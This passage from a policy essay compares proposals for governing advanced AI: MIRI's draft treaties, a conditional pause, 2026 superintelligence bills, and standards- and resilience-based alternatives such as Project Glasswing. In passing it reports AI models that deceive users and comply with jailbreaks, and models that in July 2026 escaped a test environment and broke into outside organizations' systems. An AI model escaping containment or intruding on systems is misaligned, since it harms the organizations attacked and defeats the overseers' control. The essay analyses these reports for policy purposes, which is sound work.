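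Scher and colleagues derive the figure of 16 from the training limits. Assuming low-precision arithmetic and 50% utilization, they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A hidden cluster of just under 16 H100s could therefore train a small model quickly but would take years to train a prohibited one.

Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to other states. Only parties could therefore buy and operate large numbers of AI chips, which Scher and colleagues count as a reason to join. So even a universal prohibition would offer states access to chips in return for restraint, though the United States and China would accept the same restraint as everyone else.

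The most contentious part is the restriction on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. To keep catching the same models, states would have to lower the limit on clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would then cover some home computers. Progress might slow once nobody could run large experiments, but a single discovery can bring as much progress as years of smaller improvements. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed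 about sevenfold.

The draft treaties would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring. States would prohibit the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

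Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. They concede that American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Secrecy would also be much harder to impose on machine learning now. Nuclear secrecy began with a government project, while machine learning methods are already public and companies all over the world employ people who know them. Scher and colleagues reply that only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that most people will obey a law that threatens their careers.

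### Two versions of the same treaty

The MIRI agreement closely resembles an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts share most of their wording, the same training limits and the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but differ mainly in who governs.

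The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every party has one vote. A 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, would supervise the agency and decide most questions by majority. The MIRI agreement would instead create a coalition whose Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

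Smaller changes follow the same pattern. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, while the technical body in the MIRI agreement would share everything it learned with the United States and China. The book's draft would let a proposed run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP go ahead if the agency neither answered within 30 days nor asked for more time, but the MIRI agreement always requires two signatures. All parties would pay for the book's agency, while only Council members would pay for MIRI's coalition.

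The MIRI agreement restricts research less than the book's draft does. The draft would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", as well as all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Read literally, this could apply to a programmer who made an existing chatbot cheaper to run. The MIRI agreement, which came later, adds the words "significantly" and "general-purpose" and expressly permits work on particular applications.

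Both texts provide for a review every three years, compared with every five under the NPT. In the book's version, an amendment fails if any party votes against it. The MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council amend the text by consensus and invites the other parties to make recommendations. That should make it easier to keep the treaty up to date with the technology, but it also means that two governments could rewrite it without the other parties' consent.

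### A pause that waits for a finding

Some governments might accept a duty to stop AI development but not agree that they should stop yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that could suit them. States would set a compute threshold, above which a developer would have to convince an AI safety institute that its model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. An institute could demand a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks stay below an agreed level. Accredited private auditors could check whether the developer had a sound safety culture. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

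A skeptical government would have to concede much less under this arrangement. It would give up nothing until its experts found a danger, and if the optimists are right, there would be no pause. The institutes could also consider evidence other than compute, so a better training method would not automatically make the rule ineffective.

However, the rule leaves a gap, because an institute may well be unable to conclude either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The developer has to convince the institute that the model is safe, but the run pauses when the institute finds it dangerous. A treaty's drafters would have to say whether the run stops when the institute is undecided, and their choice would determine how strict the treaty is in practice.

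Scher and colleagues think that any plan to wait and pause later relies on predicting when a new model will acquire a dangerous ability, which developers cannot do reliably. They may discover the ability only after training. A finished model is much harder to contain, because governments then have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains another. The case for the conditional treaty therefore depends heavily on how good the institutes' tests are. An immediate halt gives up a great deal for little extra safety if the tests give clear warning well before a catastrophe, but if they don't, the treaty's condition may be met too late to help.

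### One training run under four texts

Suppose a company plans to train a new general-purpose model with 10^25 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days. Three of the four draft treaties would ban the run, and the fourth would leave the decision to experts. The company might respond by cutting the run to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the original.

| | The planned 10^25 FLOP run | The same project at 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
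|---|---|---|
| Compute cap (Miotti) | Banned, since only the international consortium may work at this scale | Allowed if the company meets its government's safety rules |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Banned for a general-purpose model | Allowed if the American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| The book's draft (If Anyone Builds It) | Banned for a general-purpose model | Allowed if the agency approves, or lets the deadline pass |
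| Conditional treaty (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) | If it is above the threshold, allowed unless safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | The same test if it is still above the threshold, and otherwise no special duties |

If the company went ahead with the full run in secret, the run would cross 10^24 FLOP on the third day, so a state relying on Miotti's emergency plan would have very little time to notice. The MIRI agreement gives more warning, because a cluster of 10,000 chips should have been monitored for months before the run began. The company could split its chips across 625 sites with 16 each, but linking the sites to train one model would break the rules, and a single site would need 20 years or more to finish the run.

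Alternatively, the company could download a powerful open-weight model and improve it. The MIRI agreement would limit it to 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation it had planned. That may still be enough to teach an old model valuable new skills. If developers keep getting better results from small amounts of post-training, the parties would probably have to lower this limit before the others.

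### The case for a halt, and its price

Nobody can read a trained model's weights well enough to know what it will do in a new situation, and companies have not managed to stop their current models from deceiving users or obeying cleverly worded requests for forbidden help. Scher and colleagues infer from these shortcomings that companies will not solve the harder problem of controlling a superintelligence before they build one. They expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction.

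Scher and colleagues argue that their case holds even for readers who are less pessimistic than they are. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% far too high, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. These estimates are opinions, and the experts could share the same mistakes, but a government would need to be very sure the estimates were wrong before ignoring a risk that large.

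The same reasoning explains why the ban has to be universal. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. So even a company that fears superintelligence has a reason to build it, because it expects a rival to do so anyway.

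The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for longer because leaders could always shorten a long pause. They suggest ending it when researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in AI control and experts broadly agree that the methods work. They doubt that companies can shorten the wait by having AI do this research, because an early system might be too weak and one strong enough might already be dangerous.

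Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up any benefits of more capable AI, which they do not quantify. Industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections could expose secrets, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they might abuse. On surveillance, they answer that the present race is worse, since whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, could rule without challenge. But their belief that companies are unlikely to be able to control superintelligence weakens this answer, because it makes a dictator with an obedient one unlikely too, while the treaty would certainly expand surveillance.

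Scher and colleagues also say that the agreement cedes the American lead in AI, which may overstate the loss. American companies could keep running their existing models, and foreign rivals could not legally train anything to match the largest of them. But the United States would certainly lose the chance to move further ahead and reach superintelligence first. A government that sees AI as a race it is winning would find that very hard to accept.

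Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt could also fail, since a secret project might succeed despite the inspectors, or a new method might need far fewer chips. Their agreement allows military action against a forbidden project as a last resort and requires a departing state to give up its chip clusters, but they do not claim that these measures would always be enough. They think the rules would have worked if states had adopted them in 2025, but expect them to become less reliable with each year of delay.

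### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty. MIRI replies that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a shift in public opinion suddenly creates it, and that governments will need a text ready when that happens. This is a fair reason to draft a treaty in advance, but it doesn't explain why the two governments would sign it.

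MIRI's better answer is a sequence of smaller steps, which Scher and colleagues present as one possible path rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each starts tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
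3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them together.
4. They put the full agreement into force, and other states join.
5. Governments use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on the social problems it would cause.
6. When they have solutions, they build it under joint supervision.

The first two steps would be useful even if the third never happened. Neither would require much, and both resemble the hotlines and notifications that nuclear rivals adopted long before they cut their arsenals. But neither would stop any training runs, so the companies would continue as before until the third step. By then, the two governments would know more about each other and the models would be stronger, but the governments would still face the decision they are unwilling to make now.

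The two draft treaties differ on whether to take the staged path. A note accompanying the If Anyone Builds It draft advises against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. That advice fits the argument about yearly progress better than the staged path does, though the staged path is closer to how governments have actually reached arms control agreements.

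### The bills of 2026

Campaigners have meanwhile turned to national parliaments. In October 2025 an open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. MIRI had said that alarming events might change minds, and such events came to light the following summer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organizations.

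Miotti, who wrote the 2023 compute cap, now leads the campaign group ControlAI, which has shown a draft bill to the offices of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. His article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says the bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development for defense and economic competitiveness to continue. He rejects calls by several AI companies' chief executives to "pace" development, because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence would have the same outcome. The bill differs from his treaty, which would have stopped every model above a fixed size. A government that wants strong AI would find the bill easier to accept, but someone would have to decide which strong AI systems are on course to become superintelligent.

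ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. As Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains, the bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable human authorities. The government would monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and other inputs that could contribute to such a system, and would have to seek an international ban.

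Unlike a FLOP limit, this definition will not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but it is much harder to apply in advance. Nobody could tell from the size of the 10^25 FLOP run described above whether the finished model could disable the authorities. The bill would therefore affect that run mainly through the power over precursors, which ministers could use strictly or hardly at all.

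US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes their press statement. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also direct the government to pursue international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause goes well beyond what Miotti asks of Congress, although ControlAI advised on the bill.

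*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for TIME, treats the two bills as parts of one movement. Both would send their governments to negotiate, but neither is a treaty or could bind another country. Miotti accepts this limit, and told reporters that a national law does not solve the problem of someone building superintelligence elsewhere. He wants bilateral agreements first.

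Neither bill looked likely to pass in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's help. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was scheduled for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sanders's office expected to introduce the American bill within weeks of the announcement, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. That bill would need votes from a Republican Congress, and the president opposes its aims.

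## Critics who would use standards and sector agreements instead

The bills of 2026, like the draft treaties before them, assume that governments can identify the most dangerous AI and ban companies from building it. Some specialists in arms control and defense policy doubt this and think comparisons with nuclear weapons have misled people about what governments can do. They would regulate AI more the way governments regulate aircraft, medicines and radio, with technical standards for particular uses.

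### The case against the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis made an early version of this case in June 2023, weeks after industry leaders had compared the threat from AI to that of nuclear war. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and thought fear of a hypothetical catastrophe was distracting governments from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They also worried that relying too heavily on AI to run critical infrastructure could be dangerous, even if it didn't threaten human survival. They wanted governments to examine the larger risks step by step, as evidence came in.

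Two years later, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn developed the argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They first argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, and even armies will probably use it mostly for tasks such as supporting decisions. Governments that treat AI as a weapon may therefore neglect most of what it does.

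They also think nuclear-style plans raise false hopes of control. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them, and they argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Finally, they argue that governments working on an "IAEA for AI" have less time and energy for rules that would work. Existing institutions already cover most areas where companies and governments might use AI, from product safety to bank loans and weapons testing, and could update their rules.

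AI is more general than nuclear technology, but the claim about wasted effort is harder to support. Hatz (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on product safety law and ideas of responsible innovation. Talk of an IAEA for AI didn't prevent either one, although diplomats might have achieved more without it.

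Horowitz and Kahn are also rather quick to play down the risk that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They note that more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier for countries to acquire, and that nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a PhD takes years to earn, while anyone can copy a model in minutes. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, report that several frontier companies have since restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The restrictions show that the companies took this risk seriously, though they don't prove that the models can provide such help.

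In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose all AI arms control, not just the nuclear model. Horowitz and Kahn do want international rules, and name four institutions that could serve as models.

### Medicines, radio and the sea

Horowitz and Kahn choose four institutions that manage the safe use of things many states and people already have. The four differ a good deal, and Horowitz and Kahn don't work out how any of them would apply to AI.

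The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a new drug in the United States only after deciding that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and then, with the agency's permission, on people, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients. Afina and Lewis suggest something similar for AI, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. A company might release a medical model to a few hospitals before offering it to all hospitals. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and a chatbot has no such list of uses. The FDA is also a national regulator, so other countries need not accept its decisions.

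The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Governments meet every three or four years to revise a treaty that sets aside bands for uses such as broadcasting and satellites. Afina and Lewis think these regular revisions would suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. But countries mostly follow the radio rules without enforcement, since a country that ignores them will suffer interference too. An AI developer that skips a safety test may get ahead of its rivals. The ITU is therefore a better model for rules that everyone gains from following, such as a common format for reporting accidents, than for rules that require restraint.

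States have rarely accepted such restraint for general-purpose technologies. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* finds that no international agreement has restricted process automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. UN expert groups on cyberwarfare recommended only confidence-building measures and non-binding limits. This record supports the critics' doubts about a ban but also suggests that the standards they propose would be weak wherever a state had to give up an advantage.

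The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, divides the sea into zones. A coastal state has sovereignty over waters up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and rights to the fish and minerals up to 200. Beyond that, ships can sail freely, but each is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. An AI convention could similarly make each developer's home state responsible for its models, while other states set conditions for services sold in their markets. Shipowners often register their vessels in countries with light supervision, and AI companies might do the same. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it follows most of the rules. It might also follow an AI convention without ratifying it, but probably only where the rules suited it.

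### An aviation standard, applied to AI

The aviation body ICAO, whose audits also inspired the jurisdictional certification scheme of 2023, is the most developed of the four models for international use. It dates from the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its standards pass through five stages:

1. **Drafting.** Experts from governments and industry write a proposal. The organization's Air Navigation Commission reviews it and asks every member state for comments.
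2. **Adoption.** The Council, a group of governments elected by the members, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. The process usually takes about two years.
3. **National law.** Each state puts the standard into its own rules. A state that cannot comply must tell the organization how its rules differ.
4. **Audit.** The organization's auditors check whether the state has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working licensing system. The state then has to plan how it will correct any failings. If a serious danger remains, the organization alerts the other members.
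5. **Enforcement.** Other governments can refuse to recognize the state's certificates or can keep out its airlines.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that operates switches on electricity grids, and utilities in a dozen countries use it. Grid operators, AI companies and regulators draft a standard under which a human must be able to disconnect the agent immediately, and the company must repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model. An international AI body adopts the standard, the company's home country puts it into law, and that country's electricity regulator then certifies the agent.

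A year later, auditors find that the regulator has one inspector for the whole industry and took the company's word for the last three tests. The government promises to hire more staff and repeat the tests. If it doesn't, the AI body warns the other members, whose regulators stop accepting the certificate. The company then loses its foreign customers until its government fixes the problem, so it has good reason to lobby for stricter supervision.

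Much of the appeal of standards is that nobody in this example has to count chips or decide whether the agent is close to superintelligence. But the pressure works only because the company wants to sell abroad. If a utility adapted an open-weight model for its own grid, foreign regulators would have no certificate to reject. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while an AI company may change its model several times a year. A standard that takes two years to adopt has to set lasting duties, such as retesting after every change, because any test it names may soon be out of date.

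The certification scheme would apply this kind of audit to the training of powerful models, while Horowitz and Kahn would apply standards mainly to how people acquire and use AI.

### Anticipatory arms control

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) is closer to traditional arms control. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that frontier AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that decisions about releasing a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in Arms Control Today, they want governments, AI companies, security experts and researchers concerned with human survival to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later options.

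The three helped organize a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles based on the meeting's discussions. Humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and civilian and military authorities would be able to audit AI that advises on such decisions. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it and support stronger oversight as the risks grew. Governments would pursue "behavioral arms control", which limits what states do with a technology rather than how much of it they have.

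Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum to put this into practice. AI companies are often the first to notice a new capability, but they may need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real danger. The forum would bring the two groups together to decide which emerging capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

This approach partly supports Horowitz and Kahn, because it concentrates on two sectors, nuclear and biological security, and the principles don't call for an NPT for AI. But it puts weapons and human survival first, which is the emphasis they object to. Berke and colleagues also want international cooperation on AI to align with the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. They would combine limits on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting them, and they want everyone to share in AI's benefits. That is fairly close to the NPT's exchange,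 but it doesn't divide states into two classes.

The principles do not specify what happens when a company rejects the experts' advice. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* reports that two leading AI companies are already hiring people with backgrounds usually found in defense ministries and international security bodies. These employees do work much like that of treaty inspectors, but they answer to a chief executive and a board. The article contrasts them with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and legal powers of verification, and published a report on AI in March 2026. An existing body like this could give the forum's advice some legal force, at least for chemical weapons.

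The record of controls on weapons that nobody has yet built is discouraging. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) argues that states keep new technologies secret to prevent copying, but this also makes it hard to judge who is ahead. By the time the leader learns that its rivals are close, the technology is usually already emerging. A forum that included developers might give governments earlier warning, though developers also have secrets to protect.

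Uppsala University (2026) is more hopeful about military AI. It argues that states may have a short time to act before armed forces depend too heavily on autonomous systems to give them up. It advises willing states to form a coalition instead of waiting for consensus in the UN talks on conventional weapons. A coalition could start sooner, but it might not include the states with the most advanced military AI.

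### Learning from differences and failures

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, and argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the comparison just because the technologies differ. In Hatz's view, researchers can use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

Theories of deterrence and arms races provide terms for describing what is different about AI. One study in the review combines theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. It finds that spending more on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

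In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb. According to another study, AI developers should therefore not postpone safety work in the belief that secrecy will give them extra time at the end.

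Hatz adds that the early nuclear plans make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once considered giving an international body a monopoly on nuclear technology.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach, but a weaker one to Horowitz and Kahn, who mainly object to using nuclear institutions as templates. Hatz finds that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress its limitations, and that many researchers would rather combine features of several institutions, including the IAEA and ICAO. The last benefit Hatz lists, considering a wider range of plans, may even be what worries Horowitz and Kahn. Considering more plans helps if some of them could work, but only encourages false hopes if none can.

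The review also can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so nearly all of the researchers who wrote them presumably found the comparison worth making.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, borrows more selectively from nuclear arms control. He thinks an NPT-like treaty might stigmatize especially dangerous AI, as the NPT stigmatized acquiring nuclear weapons, but expects the stigma to have less effect because AI is easier to copy. He would start with narrower military problems, such as autonomous weapons. He also recommends a Cold War method in which one power voluntarily limits itself and keeps urging the others to respond. He thinks the European Union is most likely to begin, but since it trails the United States and China,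 its restraint might not give them much reason to follow.

### Danger before deployment

Supporters of a halt object instead that product standards may come too late, because a dangerous system could escape or cause harm while its developers were still training or testing it. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would therefore require international supervision even for some kinds of AI that are far from superintelligence.

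Recent events have strengthened this objection. As the Center for American Progress notes, the models behind the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were internal ones. The standard for grid software described above would not have applied to them, because nobody had bought them. Time may also be short. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's warning that a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model that evades human control entirely. ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a single standard.

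However, standards can apply before a product is released. The FDA regulates a drug's first human trials, and aviation authorities require a special permit before a prototype flies. An AI body could likewise require companies to keep models under test away from the open internet, admit outside observers and report every escape. Such a standard might have prevented failures like the July incidents. Horowitz and Kahn would have to extend their proposal to cover development, but not adopt a nuclear model.

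Standards are much less convincing for superintelligence. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators then changed the rules. Supporters of a halt believe the first serious failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from it. This objection to standards is very strong, but only for those who accept that companies could soon build such a system and would be unable to control it. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and a government that agrees with them has little reason to stop all large training runs.

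A government that is unsure about a halt could still support strict standards for training and testing. It would need inspectors inside the leading companies and advance notice of their largest training runs, both of which supporters of a halt also want. The two sides would still disagree about whether a company that met the standards should be allowed to continue.

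## Critics who would prepare for the spread of AI instead of preventing it

Horowitz and Kahn pointed out in AI Frontiers that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Other critics expect dangerous AI capabilities to reach almost everyone eventually, whatever a treaty forbids, so they want governments to use that time to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

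### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) responds to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of their reasoning. She agrees that AI may well help people attack power grids or make new pathogens, that some people will try, and that nobody can reliably stop them yet. But she doesn't think governments can restrict access forever.

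She reasons that the best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast once someone has reached it. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centers, but to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it has to watch more people each year.

Toner compares AI to a hypothetical nuclear weapon that needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is already like this, since a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

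The *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Governments can lengthen it from either end. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks give earlier warning, and developers delay wide availability when they keep new frontier models private. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI's ability to help novices make known pathogens. Faster progress shortens a buffer, and so would a new technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

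During the buffer, Toner would have governments teach critical infrastructure operators what is coming and help them rework their security. Software makers would build the newest models' skills into defensive products, and officials would plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests screening synthetic DNA orders, developing vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. Toner isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch, so it remains unclear whether anyone could finish such projects in time.

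### The resilience program

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to prepare whether or not they have a buffer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a thief trying to steal passwords, but a good mail filter can stop the thief's email whether a person or a model wrote it.

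They call their approach *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and sort its policies into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
2. Building knowledge and capacity, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government.
3. Defenses that help whatever AI turns into, such as early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI.
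4. Spreading AI and the control over it, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different fears about AI can agree on the first three. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

Nonproliferation works against the fourth group because it leaves powerful AI with a few companies. When many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit them all, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the companies' own staff would have the access that serious safety research needs. A country that had relied on secrecy would have few other defenses if someone leaked the model's weights.

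This objection is strong against Miotti's plan for a single multinational consortium but weaker against the Secure Chips Agreement, which would let any compliant state train its own frontier models. The MIRI agreement would stop any company from pulling further ahead, but it would concentrate power in governments because Washington and Beijing would control the rules. Open models don't guarantee variety either. If one free model is good enough, thousands of companies may build on it and share its flaws.

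The two softened their position a little in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their first essay, they had listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies they opposed. In the second, they call chip controls a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time.

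Kapoor and Narayanan are just as critical of what strict enforcement would require. Since open models trail the frontier by months, a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to license new models and restrict open weights. Governments built the nuclear regime once, but they would face the same demand for controls with every new digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later reversed the policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that writes working attacks can do great harm to others.

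### One flaw, five months

To see how a buffer runs out, suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in free code that millions of home routers use, and the model's developer has given access only to defenders. They take three weeks to confirm and report the flaw, and the volunteers who maintain the code take another two weeks to write a patch. Once the volunteers publish it, attackers have what Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, calls a complete blueprint for an attack. Routers that update themselves are safe within days, but routers that nobody updates are in more danger than before the patch was published.

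After five months, an open model with similar skills appears. Attackers can then use it to search for flaws, and they will find the ones that defenders missed, reported but didn't fix, or fixed in updates that users never installed. The buffer therefore has to be long enough for the slowest step, which is usually fixing the flaws or getting users to install the fixes rather than finding them.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

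Anthropic did something very close to this in 2026. The company said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would withhold the model from the public and give it to about 50 organizations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. It called the effort Project Glasswing and committed $100 million in credits for using the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, wanted people to prepare for similar capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. In June the company invited about 150 more organizations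 to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Large organizations made good use of the head start. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Business customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model already on sale. They could work quickly because they were fixing their own code.

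Volunteers were much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. The company had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629, up from 421 in early September. At that pace of roughly 100 patches a month, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports. This overstates the backlog, since many reports will turn out to be harmless, but four years is far longer than any buffer Anthropic expected.

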